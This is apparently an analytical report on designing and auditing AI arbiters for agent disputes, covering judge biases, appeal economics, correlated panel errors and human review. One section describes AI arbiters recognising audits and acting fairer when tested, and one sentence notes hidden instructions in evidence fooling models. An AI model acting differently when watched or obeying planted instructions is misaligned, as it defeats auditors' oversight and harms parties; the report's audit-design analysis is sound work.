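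| | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each type of text, and the models are several generations old. With film summaries by GPT-3.5, models and people chose the AI text about equally often. The gap between models and people for advertisements is still too large to ignore. A similar bias in an arbiter could disadvantage a shopkeeper who writes their own statement in a dispute with a company whose AI agent drafts one. An auditor can test for this by having a model rewrite the shopkeeper's statement without adding facts, then checking whether the arbiter's decision changes.

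Showing the arbiter each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first item on average, but it can hide other biases. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first item in 80% of cases and, in the rest, chooses AI text 90% of the time. Averaged over both orders, it chooses AI text in only 58% of cases (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). Cases where the ruling is the same in both orders show these other biases more clearly.

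A model may prefer AI text in general without preferring its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to separate these preferences. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, after adjusting for each writer's appeal to all five models and each chooser's general preference for AI text. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the data show no clear self-preference, although the experiment would probably have detected one of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that sells related measurements, but anyone can recalculate the figures from public data.

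The analysis also shows how a large number of runs can mislead an auditor. Counting all 21,828 choices as independent would have made the own-text preference look conclusive, but results varied between pairings of models about four times as much as that calculation assumes. Żatuchin estimates that a similar study with five models and 200 choices per pairing would have a 66% chance of detecting a five-point preference. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 would increase that chance to 85%, while keeping it at 200 but using eight models would increase it to 86%. Adding models therefore improves detection with far fewer choices than repeating the test on the same models.

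Awuni and colleagues found that judges preferred answers from related models. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, although no judge assessed its own answers. When the researchers compared different judges' support for the same answers, Qwen and Yi showed the same preference for their own family, 7.6 points. Comparing one judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is less reliable, because the answers may differ in quality. By that measure, Qwen appeared heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. Familiarity may be part of the cause of the preference, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge.

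In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did, but this average includes answers the judge itself had written. Some self-preference is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference occurred mostly when the judge had got the task wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' votes for themselves with their votes for another model. In this comparison, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

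*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, studied models that screen CVs. Its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), puts self-preference at 68% to 88% and describes the bias against human-written CVs as particularly strong. A general preference for AI-written text, rather than for a model's own output, could explain much of this bias.

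An operator can reduce the risk by choosing an arbiter from a different model family than either party's agent. It could also have an unrelated model restate both submissions in one style. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which such rewriting cut self-preference by a third to a half. Each party should check the new version against its original, since a rewrite can drop an important qualification.

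*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) presents a formal limit on how much harm a measured bias can do. In tests with four judges, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, so the adjustment sometimes changed the results considerably. The limit applies only to biases that someone has measured.

None of these experiments tested an AI arbiter in a dispute between two agents. Most had a model choose the better of two answers or descriptions. Wen and colleagues came closest by using real disputes, but these were between bettors, and the researchers didn't swap the parties. An auditor can draw a good list of biases to look for from this evidence, but can't use it to predict how large they will be in a dispute over a late delivery.

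### When one side has the stronger agent

An arbiter can pass every party-swap test and still favour whoever has the better agent, because swapping the names doesn't change either side's arguments. Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured a similar advantage in bargaining in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where buyers' and sellers' agents haggled over real products. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer's agent was also given its own budget, and the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost.

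Replacing the seller's agent with one of three weaker models reduced the average sale price by 9.5%, compared with using DeepSeek-R1 on both sides. The worst, GPT-3.5, sold for 14.1% less. When the buyer's agent was replaced instead, the buyer paid up to about 2% more. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every combination of agents completed. The products ranged from electronics to houses, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so the houses probably dominate the result. All the models are now old, and the gap between two current agents could be larger or smaller.

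If the parties later disagree, an impartial arbiter will normally enforce the price they agreed on, even a poor one. Correcting it would mean rewriting a valid contract because one side bargained badly. The best protection is a limit that the principal sets in advance and software enforces. Instructions alone are not enough, because Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8% in the same experiment.

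The effect of one side arguing better than the other in the same dispute is easier to measure. The auditor can take cases with known answers, assign a strong agent to the side that should win and a weak agent to the other, and then swap the agents. If the side that should win does so in 92% of cases with the strong agent and 81% with the weak one, having the better agent raises its win rate by 11 percentage points.

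The operator can reduce the advantage of having a better agent by making the arbiter rely less on argument. The arbiter can ask both sides the same questions and take dates and amounts from independent records. The forum could also offer every party the same agent to prepare its case. That would help a small business most, though a large company could still pay for a better agent.

### When one side uses the forum often

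In a 1974 essay, the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that "repeat players" have an advantage over people who go to court once. Repeat players know the procedure, keep better records and can settle cases likely to set a precedent against them. Alexander Colvin found a similar pattern in a 2011 study of 3,945 American employment arbitrations. Employees won less often, and received less, against employers with several cases. They did worse still when the same arbitrator had handled more than one of the employer's cases.

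Colvin's findings about returning employers do not necessarily show bias, because experience can help an employer even before a neutral arbitrator. The findings about repeated pairings of the same employer and arbitrator, however, raise the suspicion that some arbitrators favour clients who might hire them again. This suspicion also applies to AI, because the company that runs a model wants to keep its largest customers, even though the model has no career to protect.

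Experience may help frequent users more with an AI arbiter than with a human one. A marketplace with 500 cases a month can see which wording wins, and if it has access to the same model, it can test a case a thousand times before filing. A customer with one complaint about a sofa won't do this. Keeping the model and its instructions secret would make the problem worse, because the marketplace could still learn from the rulings in its past cases, while the customer would have no past cases to learn from. Giving everyone a free practice version of the arbiter would be fairer.

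An auditor can't tell from win rates alone how much of frequent users' advantage is unfair, because a company that settles its weak cases will win most of the rest, even before a perfect arbiter. The auditor should instead compare the arbiter's error rates for frequent and occasional users. To measure how much presentation contributes to the advantage, the auditor could rewrite a newcomer's submission in an experienced user's style without changing the facts.

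### Arbiters that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution only during it. An AI arbiter could also behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed it to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance, though less accurately than people. If training has made a model especially even-handed when a question looks like a bias test, its audit results will overstate its fairness in real use. A simpler possibility is that the vendor tuned the arbiter on published test cases, which could also inflate its results.

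An arbiter may recognise test cases by their round sums, invented company names or a nearly identical case that arrives a minute later. To make them harder to recognise, the auditor can adapt closed cases and submit them through the normal channel, mixed with live ones. The auditor should submit the two versions of a case several days apart. If the arbiter consults its earlier rulings, it must not see its ruling on the first version when it decides the second. Test cases also need a marker that stops their rulings from moving money, stored where the arbiter can't read it.

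To check whether an arbiter behaves differently when it is being tested, an auditor can add an obvious sign of a test to a random half of the cases, such as a sentence identifying them as part of a fairness audit. If the arbiter is less biased in those cases, it responds to signs of a test, and a result from an undisguised audit can't be trusted. The auditor can also swap the parties in a sample of recent live cases and see whether rulings change as often as in the prepared set. Neither check can prove that the arbiter treats tests and real cases alike, because it may recognise signs that the auditor overlooked.

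### What a published score needs to state

Kotecha's ADP draft includes a sample registry entry for an AI arbiter built on GPT-4 Turbo, with 15,420 completed cases. The entry gives a "fairnessScore" of 0.91 and bias figures of 0.02 for gender, 0.03 for organisation size and 0.01 for claim amount. The numbers are only illustrations, but the draft doesn't define any of the measures, so a service could follow it exactly and publish scores that nobody can interpret.

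A reader can't tell which definition of fairness the 0.91 refers to, or whether 1 would be a perfect score. The sample entry for a human arbitrator has 0.94, but the two scores are comparable only if both arbitrators took the same test. The 0.03 could be a gap in win rates, a gap in error rates or a correlation. The entry gives no direction for it, so the bias could favour large organisations or small ones, and "large" isn't defined. It is also unclear what gender bias means in a dispute between two companies' agents. The entry has no figures for order, length, formatting or AI provider.

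Suppose the 0.03 means that large organisations win three percentage points more often, with win rates near 50%. If the audit covered 200 cases in each group, the 95% interval would run from about −7 to +13 points, so the arbiter might actually favour small organisations. If it covered all 15,420 cases, half from each group, the interval would be about 1.4 to 4.6 points. Even then, the difference wouldn't prove bias, because large organisations might have had better cases.

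An informative entry would describe the test as well as the result. For example, it could report that an auditor swapped the names of a large and a small company in 600 cases and that 40 rulings changed, 29 in favour of the large company and 11 in favour of the small one. The gap would be 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.1. The entry should also give the date, the model version, the instructions, the largest acceptable gap and the share of rulings that changed when the auditor reran the cases with the names unchanged. If the model or its instructions change, the service should mark the result as out of date until it has repeated the test.

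The draft recommends that services publish their audit methods and let parties challenge an arbiter over bias, but it doesn't require either. The sample entry links to audit results on the website of Kotecha's own company, which runs the service. An independent auditor would be more credible, especially if it released its test cases only after replacing them.

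## Designing an appeal

Even an arbiter that treats every group of parties alike will decide some cases wrongly. An appeal is a party's request that a different or larger body re-examine a ruling. The designer of an appeal process has to choose who may appeal, on what grounds and with what new evidence, who decides the appeal, what it costs and when the case ends.

### Three existing designs

The table compares the procedures in GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the ADRP draft that Ben Stone submitted to the IETF, and the current documentation from Kleros, which uses human jurors.

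| | GenLayer | ADRP | Kleros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Anyone | Either principal | Anyone |
| Who decides | New validators join the original ones, and the number doubles each round | Five arbiters from another part of the pool, four of whom must agree | A new jury about twice the size |
| Price | A bond, which the appellant may lose | 1.5 times the first fee | Both sides usually pay towards the next jury |
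| When it ends | A majority agrees, every validator has taken part or nobody appeals in time | After one appeal | Nobody pays for another round, or the jury reaches its maximum size |

In GenLayer, the new validators first decide whether the ruling needs another look. If they think so, a new leader decides the case again and the whole group votes on the result. If the group grows from five to eleven and the original five repeat a four-to-one vote for the wrong side, five of the six new validators would have to vote the other way to correct it. GenLayer elsewhere describes the larger group as "fresh", which suggests that the original validators drop out, so a party should check which version applies.

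ADRP has no rule for an appeal in which only three of the five arbiters agree. Presumably the first ruling stands. The draft also doesn't require the payment service to wait until the appeal deadline has passed, so a company building the system would have to add that delay.

A Kleros jury starts with three people by default. Each appeal normally doubles the number and adds one, which gives juries of 7, 15 and 31. The eventual winner gets its fees back, according to a post on the Kleros blog. In the FAQ, the refund goes to the losing side, which looks like a mistake.

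None of the three appears to require any particular ground for an appeal. Having to give a reason might discourage a person, but an agent can write a plausible complaint in seconds. A required ground is therefore useful only if someone can check it quickly. For example, the appellant might have to identify a contract term misquoted in the ruling or a document omitted from it.

An appeal process also needs a rule for new evidence. ADRP treats an appeal as another filing and refunds half the fee to a losing party that brought new evidence, so a party could reduce its risk by withholding a document until the appeal. A better rule would admit only evidence that the party couldn't have produced earlier and public facts that the first panel missed.

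### Why losing parties help to find mistakes

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why an appeal can be a better investment than a stronger first panel. Improving the first hearing raises the cost of every case, whereas an appeal body sits only when a losing party asks it to. That party often has information the arbiter lacked, such as what it delivered. If parties that lost wrongly appeal more often than those that lost rightly, the appealed cases are more likely than average to need correcting.

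Suppose 14% of first rulings are wrong, 80% of wrongly losing parties and 10% of rightly losing parties appeal, and the appeal body is right 90% of the time. For 1,000 rulings, the result is:

| | First ruling wrong | First ruling right |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 140 | 860 |
| Appeals | 112 | 86 |
| Wrong after an appeal | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Wrong because nobody appealed | 28 | 0 |

The final error rate is about 4.8% (47.8 out of 1,000). If every loser appealed, the appeal body would hear five times as many cases and wrongly overturn 86 correct rulings, which would raise the error rate to 10%.

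Which cases are appealed matters more here than the accuracy of the appeal body. A second panel that was right only 86% of the time, the same as the first, would still reduce the error rate to 5.6% if the parties appealed selectively, but wouldn't reduce it at all if they all appealed. These figures assume that the second panel's mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

More than half of the remaining errors are rulings that nobody challenged. An operator can find some of these by having an independent panel decide a random sample of closed cases again. ADRP recommends this as a precaution against collusion between arbiters.

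In practice, the parties may be less selective than in the example above, where 55% of appeals succeed. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. If only a quarter succeeded in the example and the other figures stayed the same, 56% of the parties that rightly lost would be appealing, and the final error rate would be 8.8%. The comparison is loose because American appeal courts mostly review legal errors and don't rehear the facts. Still, if few appeals succeed, an operator should check whether parties are filing too many weak appeals or the second panel is repeating the first panel's mistakes.

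Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that the sorting would break down. If only wronged parties appealed, a rational judge would treat any appeal as proof of a mistake and reverse every ruling, so every loser would then appeal. Shavell answered that procedural rules should forbid judges from drawing this inference, but Schwartz doubted that rational judges would comply. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, defended his assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial.

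An operator of AI arbiters can do something courts can't, which is to give the second panel the original file as if it were a new case, without the first ruling or any sign of an appeal. The panel then can't defer to the first ruling or infer anything from the fact that someone appealed. GenLayer's procedure rules this out because its new validators start by reviewing the existing result.

### When an appeal costs an agent almost nothing

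Shavell's argument depends on parties that deserved to lose having some reason not to appeal. A person may decide that an appeal isn't worth an afternoon's work, but an agent can file one in seconds. If $75 is at stake and the appeal body is wrong 10% of the time, an appeal by a party that deserved to lose is worth $7.50 on average. Without a fee, the agent should appeal every time, and the final error rate rises to 10%.

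Cheap appeals also help wronged parties that would otherwise give up. If every wronged party appealed, the error rate would be below 4.8% as long as fewer than 39% of the parties that rightly lost also appealed. Appeals should therefore be cheap for parties that win them and expensive for parties that lose them.

A fee that the appellant gets back only if it wins does this. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *g* the amount at stake and *f* the fee. Appealing is worthwhile if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which means

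*f*/*g* < *p*/(1 − *p*)

High fees are a poor substitute for an accurate appeal body. If the body is right 90% of the time, a party that deserved to lose has a 10% chance of winning its appeal, so a fee that is refunded only if the appeal succeeds should deter it once the fee exceeds 11% of the stake. A wronged party has a 90% chance and could rationally risk up to nine times the stake. If the body is right only 60% of the time, the fee has to exceed 67% of the stake to deter undeserved appeals, and a fee above 150% would deter deserved ones too.

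The calculation assumes that a party knows whether it was wronged. An agent may be too confident in its principal's case, and no fee can separate good appeals from bad ones if the parties can't tell them apart. As a remedy, Shavell's 2010 paper suggests letting the appellant choose a cheap preliminary review instead of a full appeal. The appeal body looks at the case briefly and decides whether to hear it. Shavell found no legal system that offers both options at the same level.

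In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The review shows that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. With these figures, a case should end if the initial chance of reversal is below about 23%, go to review if it is between 23% and 69%, and go straight to appeal if it is above 69%. An arbitration service would have much smaller costs but could use the same method, with one model reviewing the file before the operator pays for an appeal panel. This would save money only if the model can recognise the first panel's mistakes.

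ADRP's rule that four of five arbiters must agree also protects against mass appeals. Suppose each arbiter is right 80% of the time, their votes are independent and the first ruling stands unless enough of them reject it. The table shows the final error rate, again starting from 14%.

| | Selective appeals | Every loser appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five can overturn | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Four of five can overturn | 5.8% | 4.3% |

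Requiring four votes reduces the share of wrong rulings that a panel overturns from 94% to 74%, but it also reduces the share of correct rulings overturned from 5.8% to 0.7%. The stricter rule is therefore worse when parties choose their appeals carefully and better when they appeal everything.

### Why a larger panel may repeat the mistake

GenLayer and Kleros respond to an appeal partly by adding arbiters. The jury theorem supports this if the arbiters' errors are independent, but AI models often make the same mistakes. Suppose each arbiter is right 80% of the time, and that in 60% of cases they all vote alike, while in the rest they vote independently. If *M* is the chance that a majority of independent arbiters is right, the panel's accuracy is

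0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × *M*

For five arbiters, *M* is 94.2%, so the panel is right 85.7% of the time. A panel of eleven is right 87.5% of the time. Even if *M* reached 100%, the panel's accuracy couldn't exceed 88%, because all the arbiters would still be wrong together in 12% of cases.

Appeals make this problem more serious because the first panel's mistakes are overrepresented among the cases appealed. The panel of five is wrong in 14.3% of cases, and in 84% of those every arbiter of this kind gives the same wrong answer. A new panel of eleven would therefore correct only 16% of the mistakes. If 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones are appealed, as before, the final error rate would be 12.5%, compared with 4.8% for an appeal body whose mistakes are unrelated to the first panel's.

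Deciding each appeal by coin toss would lower the error rate to 12.9%, almost as low as with the eleven arbiters, which shows how little the arbiters add. The coin toss lowers the error rate only because most of the appeals in the example are justified, and every sensible loser would appeal if appeals were free and decided this way.

A second panel must therefore be able to catch what the first one missed. It could search for evidence separately, use a specialist database or include a person. Drawing arbiters from another part of the pool, as ADRP does, helps only if their weaknesses differ from the first panel's. The draft recommends diversity in operators, jurisdictions and model providers, but Kohli found that using different providers did little to reduce the overlap in models' errors.

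The operator can test a proposed appeal panel on settled cases that the first panel got wrong, along with some it got right. The share of mistakes it corrects is far more informative than its overall accuracy. In the example, the panel of eleven is 87.5% accurate overall but leaves 84% of the first panel's mistakes in place.

Larger panels are also harder to bribe. Someone who has bribed two of three Kleros jurors must bribe four of seven after an appeal, then eight of 15 and 16 of 31. According to notes on Kleros from Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, the possibility of many appeals is enough to provide this defence, so most cases never need a large jury.

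*Kleros* gives jurors a financial reason to vote as a future jury would, because they lose a deposit if their vote differs from the result of the last appeal round (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021). They also can't collude with future jurors who haven't been chosen yet. But a juror who expects later juries to misread a contract has the same incentive to misread it too. Extra AI arbiters are also a weak defence against instructions hidden in the evidence, since one hidden sentence may fool every copy of a model.

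### The price of appealing a $250 booking

In ADRP's hotel example, the business recovered $175 of its $250 and could appeal for the remaining $75. The first fee was $25, so the appeal would cost $37.50. If the business forfeits the whole fee when it loses, it breaks even at a chance of success of

37.50 ÷ (75 + 37.50) = 1/3

If it forfeits only half, or $18.75, it breaks even with a one in five chance of winning (18.75 ÷ 93.75). An appeal is profitable on average only when the chance of winning is above the break-even point.

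Both figures assume that a win brings the full $75 and a complete refund of the appeal fee, that a loss leaves the $175 untouched, and that the business cares only about the average result. They ignore staff time, the arbiters' own 2% charge and the half of the first fee that the business had already lost. Changing the assumptions can make a large difference. With the whole fee at risk, the break-even chance becomes:

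- 30% if winning also recovers the $12.50 lost from the first fee
- 42% if the appeal takes $10 of a manager's time
- 49% if there is a 10% chance that the appeal panel takes away the $175 as well
- 50% if even a successful appellant doesn't get the appeal fee back

ADRP doesn't state whether an appeal can leave the appellant worse off. Allowing this would discourage weak appeals, but it would also discourage a party that was awarded only part of what it was due from appealing for the rest. A simple compromise is to let the panel reduce the appellant's award only if the other side appeals too.

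The hotel has more reason to appeal than the business. It lost $175 and would pay the same $37.50 fee, so its break-even chance is about 18%. A fee based on the amount under appeal instead of the booking price would treat the two sides more evenly.

The fee also has a ceiling. For a $100,000 transaction, the first fee is capped at $1,000 and the appeal costs $1,500. A party that could win back the full price should appeal if its chance of winning is above about 1.5%, so the fee would deter almost no appeals. The draft's data format would also reject the $1,500 fee, because it allows no fee above $1,000.

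### Parties that can't afford to appeal

A refundable fee doesn't help a party that doesn't have the cash. In a $5,000 dispute under ADRP, a small firm would need $500 to file and $750 to appeal, while the price may still be in escrow. On Aragon, an older blockchain court, the cost rose steeply with each appeal. According to Aragon's *Appeals*, the first three appeals went to panels of 9, 27 and 81 jurors, and the appellant had to put up three times the panel's fees. At $5 per juror, that would be $135 for the first appeal and $1,215 for the third.

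Unequal access to appeals can make final outcomes unfair even when the first rulings were fair. Suppose there are 1,000 rulings against small sellers and 1,000 against large ones, with 14% wrong in each group. If 40% of wronged small sellers appeal, compared with 95% of large ones, and the other figures are as before, the final error rate is 9.8% for small sellers and 2.9% for large ones. An auditor who examined only the first rulings would find no difference between the groups. Fairness tests should therefore cover the rulings that stand after appeals.

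The prospect of an appeal can also change the first ruling. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that it improves decisions because adjudicators want to avoid being overruled. But Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, shows that a judge who strongly dislikes reversal may favour the richer side even without personal bias, since a poor loser is less likely to appeal. Kleros jurors and GenLayer's operators could face the same temptation because they have deposits at risk. In a close case, a juror who expects that only one side can afford an appeal can protect the deposit by voting for that side.

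Kleros lets outsiders contribute to either side's appeal and share in the gain, so a poor party with a strong case may find backers. The winner of a round may need backers too, because in some Kleros applications a side that doesn't raise its share of the next round's fees loses by default. Nethermind's notes mention insurance that a party buys before the ruling to cover later appeal fees. GenLayer lets anyone pay the processing costs of an appeal. But backers need to see the evidence before they risk money, which is a problem if the contract is confidential, and few will study a claim as small as $75.

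For small claims, the operator could let each principal file one or two appeals a year without paying in advance, and charge the fee only if the appeal fails. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a forum post on the system's design, proposes that both parties deposit the fees at the start and that the winner get its deposit back. A party can then pursue a claim worth less than the cost of deciding it. Both sides also have a reason to settle, since together they lose money by continuing.

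### Floods of filings

ADRP's draft acknowledges that a rich company could keep paying fees to harass a rival. It suggests suspending accounts after repeated frivolous filings and limiting each principal's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. Read literally, the limit would shut out small firms, because a business would need 200 transactions in 30 days to file a single claim, or 400 to file and appeal it if appeals count as filings. A marketplace with 100,000 transactions could file 500 times.

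A fairer limit would start with a fixed allowance, such as two filings a month, and add a percentage for large users. It should apply to each verified principal, because a limit on each agent would reward firms for creating more agents. Failed appeals should count more toward the limit than successful ones, so that a firm with many genuine complaints can still appeal.

Letting anyone appeal is useful for public questions, such as who won an election, because an outsider who spots a mistake can correct it and earn a reward. In a private dispute, however, a competitor could appeal only to delay a payment, and might be willing to lose the bond to do so. Either the principals should have to approve an outsider's appeal, or the bond should be large enough to compensate them for the delay.

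### When a ruling should be final

Without a limit on appeals, a party that deserves to lose can win by persisting. If it had a 10% chance of winning each round, it would have a 52% chance of winning at least once in seven rounds. The wrong ruling would then stand if the other side had stopped paying to contest the case.

Under the assumptions that gave a final error rate of 4.8%, a second appeal would reduce the rate to 3.5% and add only 34 hearings per 1,000 cases. But it requires a third body whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first two, and AI panels of that kind are hard to find. Further appeals could not bring the rate below 2.8%, because in 28 of the 1,000 cases the wronged party never appeals. ADRP's limit of one appeal is reasonable for small sums, provided the appeal panel is really different from the body that made the first decision.

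The time allowed for an appeal matters as much as the number of rounds. ADRP gives a principal 12 hours to appeal a ruling by an AI panel, so the deadline for appealing a ruling issued at 6 p.m. on Friday is 6 a.m. on Saturday, which may be before anyone has read it. The draft allows 72 hours for a claim and four for a ruling. If it also allowed 72 hours for an appeal and four for the second ruling, the whole process would take 152 hours. That fits within the seven days that the money stays in escrow, provided every panel rules on time.

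Some mistakes are discovered only after the appeal deadline, for instance when an operator learns that a software fault affected 300 rulings or that a key invoice was forged. GenLayer treats a result as permanent once that deadline has passed. Taking money back months later would be unfair to an honest party that has already spent it. The operator could instead let the ruling stand and compensate the wronged party from a reserve funded by fees, recovering the money from the other side only if that side committed fraud.

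Finality is more dangerous when later arbiters have to take account of earlier rulings, as they do under ADRP. Suppose a panel misreads a clause in a standard order form, and 40 later buyers each have a $75 dispute over the same clause. Later panels follow the ruling, so a buyer's chance of winning an appeal falls to perhaps 20%. That is below the one-in-three chance needed to justify a $37.50 fee, so nobody appeals and panels keep applying the misreading.

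If the ruling on the clause had gone against a seller that faces all 40 buyers, the seller would have $3,000 at stake, and a $37.50 appeal would be worthwhile with a chance of success of just over 1%. Mistakes that hurt frequent users are therefore much more likely to be appealed than mistakes that hurt occasional ones. Shavell's 2010 paper identifies the general problem that an appellant may gain nothing from a reversal's effect on other people's cases.

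ADRP also keeps every ruling permanently, including those overturned on appeal. Its index lists the order template, type of claim, verdict, arbiter and signing time, but not whether the ruling still stands. An arbiter that finds a ruling would need to look for a later one in the same case to learn whether the first was overturned.

An operator can limit the damage by marking overturned rulings and notifying the parties in every case that relied on them. It should also treat unappealed rulings as examples that later arbiters may reject, and make a ruling binding only if an independent body has checked it. When one clause keeps producing disputes, the operator can pay for a test appeal itself, since no single buyer has enough at stake to do so.

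## Giving human reviewers real control

AI panels tend to repeat one another's mistakes, so giving an appeal to a person can strengthen it. But that person may sign a ruling without having had a fair chance of finding the mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

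### Conditions for a meaningful review

A human reviewer, meaning a person with power to change a ruling that a machine drafted or issued, needs six things:

- the record, including the original submissions and logs as well as any summary a model made of them
- time to read it before the deadline
- competence in the subject and knowledge of the mistakes the system tends to make
- independence from anyone who gains from a particular result or from quick approvals
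- authority to change the result without asking permission
- a remedy that still works, such as money that is still in escrow

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases that the system got wrong. Overriding the system also should not hurt a reviewer's career, as it will if the employer ranks reviewers by how many cases they close.

If one condition is missing, the others may not be enough, even when no AI is involved. In Los Angeles, a debt collector can ask for a default judgment if the debtor doesn't respond to the lawsuit, and court staff check the papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues estimated in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, in which they have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers examined 92 requests that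 the court had granted and found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a debt that was too old.

The attorneys were qualified and had the files, and a judge could have refused any request. Lack of time was probably the main problem, but the staff also had no standard checklist, and few debtors respond to point out mistakes.

### No human, some humans or a human on every award

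The schemes for AI arbitration give people very different roles.

| | GenLayer | ADRP | AI Led Arbitration Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person decides | Never | Transactions above $1,000 | Every award |
| Time allowed | – | 24 hours | Five business days after the parties' comments are due |
| What the person can change | – | The whole ruling | Any part of the AI's draft |
| After the ruling | Appeal to more AI validators | One appeal, with legal review | Correction of clerical and calculation errors |

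GenLayer's procedure has no human reviewer. People have some control before a dispute begins, because they write the contracts and choose the validators' models. Once a ruling is made, only other validators can change it, and nobody can after the appeal deadline. The procedure also doesn't include a human signature that could falsely suggest somebody had checked the ruling. A firm that wants a person involved would have to write that into its contract, for example by delaying payment for a day so that a named person can refer the case elsewhere.

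Under the IETF's ADRP draft, people decide disputes over larger transactions. A buyer can mark an item in an order as "human_review_required", but for purchases of up to $1,000 this label sends the dispute to an AI panel. The draft describes these panels as a model plus a "curated checker" and doesn't specify whether the checker is a person. Stone's plan for the trial period would make the label mandatory if too few orders contained usable acceptance criteria, which could send more disputes marked for human review to AI panels.

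A threshold based only on price also misses some serious cases. A dispute over a $250 booking can cost a firm a $20,000 contract, and an agent can split a large order into smaller ones that each stay below the limit. The operator should therefore add other triggers for human review, such as a divided panel, a type of case that is new to the arbiter, or a remedy that would shut a seller out of a marketplace.

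The American Arbitration Association assigns a person to every AI-led case. It launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for documents-only construction disputes between two parties who opt in. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, cover any two-party dispute on its online platform. These are ordinary commercial disputes, not disputes between AI agents.

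The AI summarises both sides' submissions, and the parties comment on the summaries. It then drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. Formally, the arbitrator has the full record and complete authority.

The reviewer's independence is less secure because the AI picks the reviewer from the association's roster, and the rules give no criteria for its choice. If a party objects, for example because of bias, the association removes the reviewer and the AI picks another. Nothing suggests that the AI favours reviewers who approve its drafts, but an outsider couldn't rule this out. A publicly verifiable random draw, which ADRP already requires, would remove the doubt.

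It is also unclear how much time the reviewer spends on each case. The five business days cover both the AI's drafting and the person's review, with no minimum for the review. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's statement that its system could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, but that saving doesn't show whether the review is careful or very quick.

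The arbitrator can't reconsider a decision after signing it. For ten business days the parties can ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The arbitrator can fix a wrong total, for example, but can't revisit a contract term that the AI misread. The parties also agree never to call the arbitrator to testify, so a party that suspects the arbitrator approved the AI's draft without properly reviewing it has no easy way to find out. The rules don't require the association to publish how often its arbitrators change a draft.

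The $2,500 filing fee is ten times the price of the hotel room booked in the wrong Portland. Having a person review every award may suit construction companies, but small purchases by agents need a cheaper process.

### How many reviewers it takes

Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose agents make one million transactions a day, about twice the volume that Arc handled in October. People dispute 1.5% of them, the rate Kota reports for UMA, and appeal 10% of the rulings. If each appeal takes a person 30 minutes, the operator needs

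1,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.10 × 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 94

reviewers, each working eight hours a day. The number grows quickly if people also see cases that nobody appealed.

| Cases that go to a person | Cases a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 1,500 | 94 |
| Disputes that split the AI panel (18%) | 2,700 | 169 |
| Disputes the AI panel couldn't settle confidently (53%) | 7,950 | 497 |
| All disputes | 15,000 | 938 |

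The 18% and 53% come from Kota's panel of three models. In that experiment, 44% of the panel's wrong answers were on questions that split the vote, and 94% were in the larger group. The extra 328 reviewers would therefore see about half of the mistakes, which reviewers would otherwise see only if a party appealed. Real disputes are probably harder than Kota's questions, so both shares could be higher.

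These staffing figures assume that nobody takes a break and cases arrive evenly. Covering weekends with people who work five days a week would raise the number of reviewers from 94 to about 130. But if people disputed only 0.4% of transactions, as in Wen and colleagues' count of Polymarket events, 25 reviewers could handle the appeals.

An operator can also reduce the number of reviewers it needs by giving each case less time. If reviewers spent four minutes on each case, as Los Angeles court staff do, the operator would need 67 of them instead of 497. It could still claim that a person had reviewed every doubtful case.

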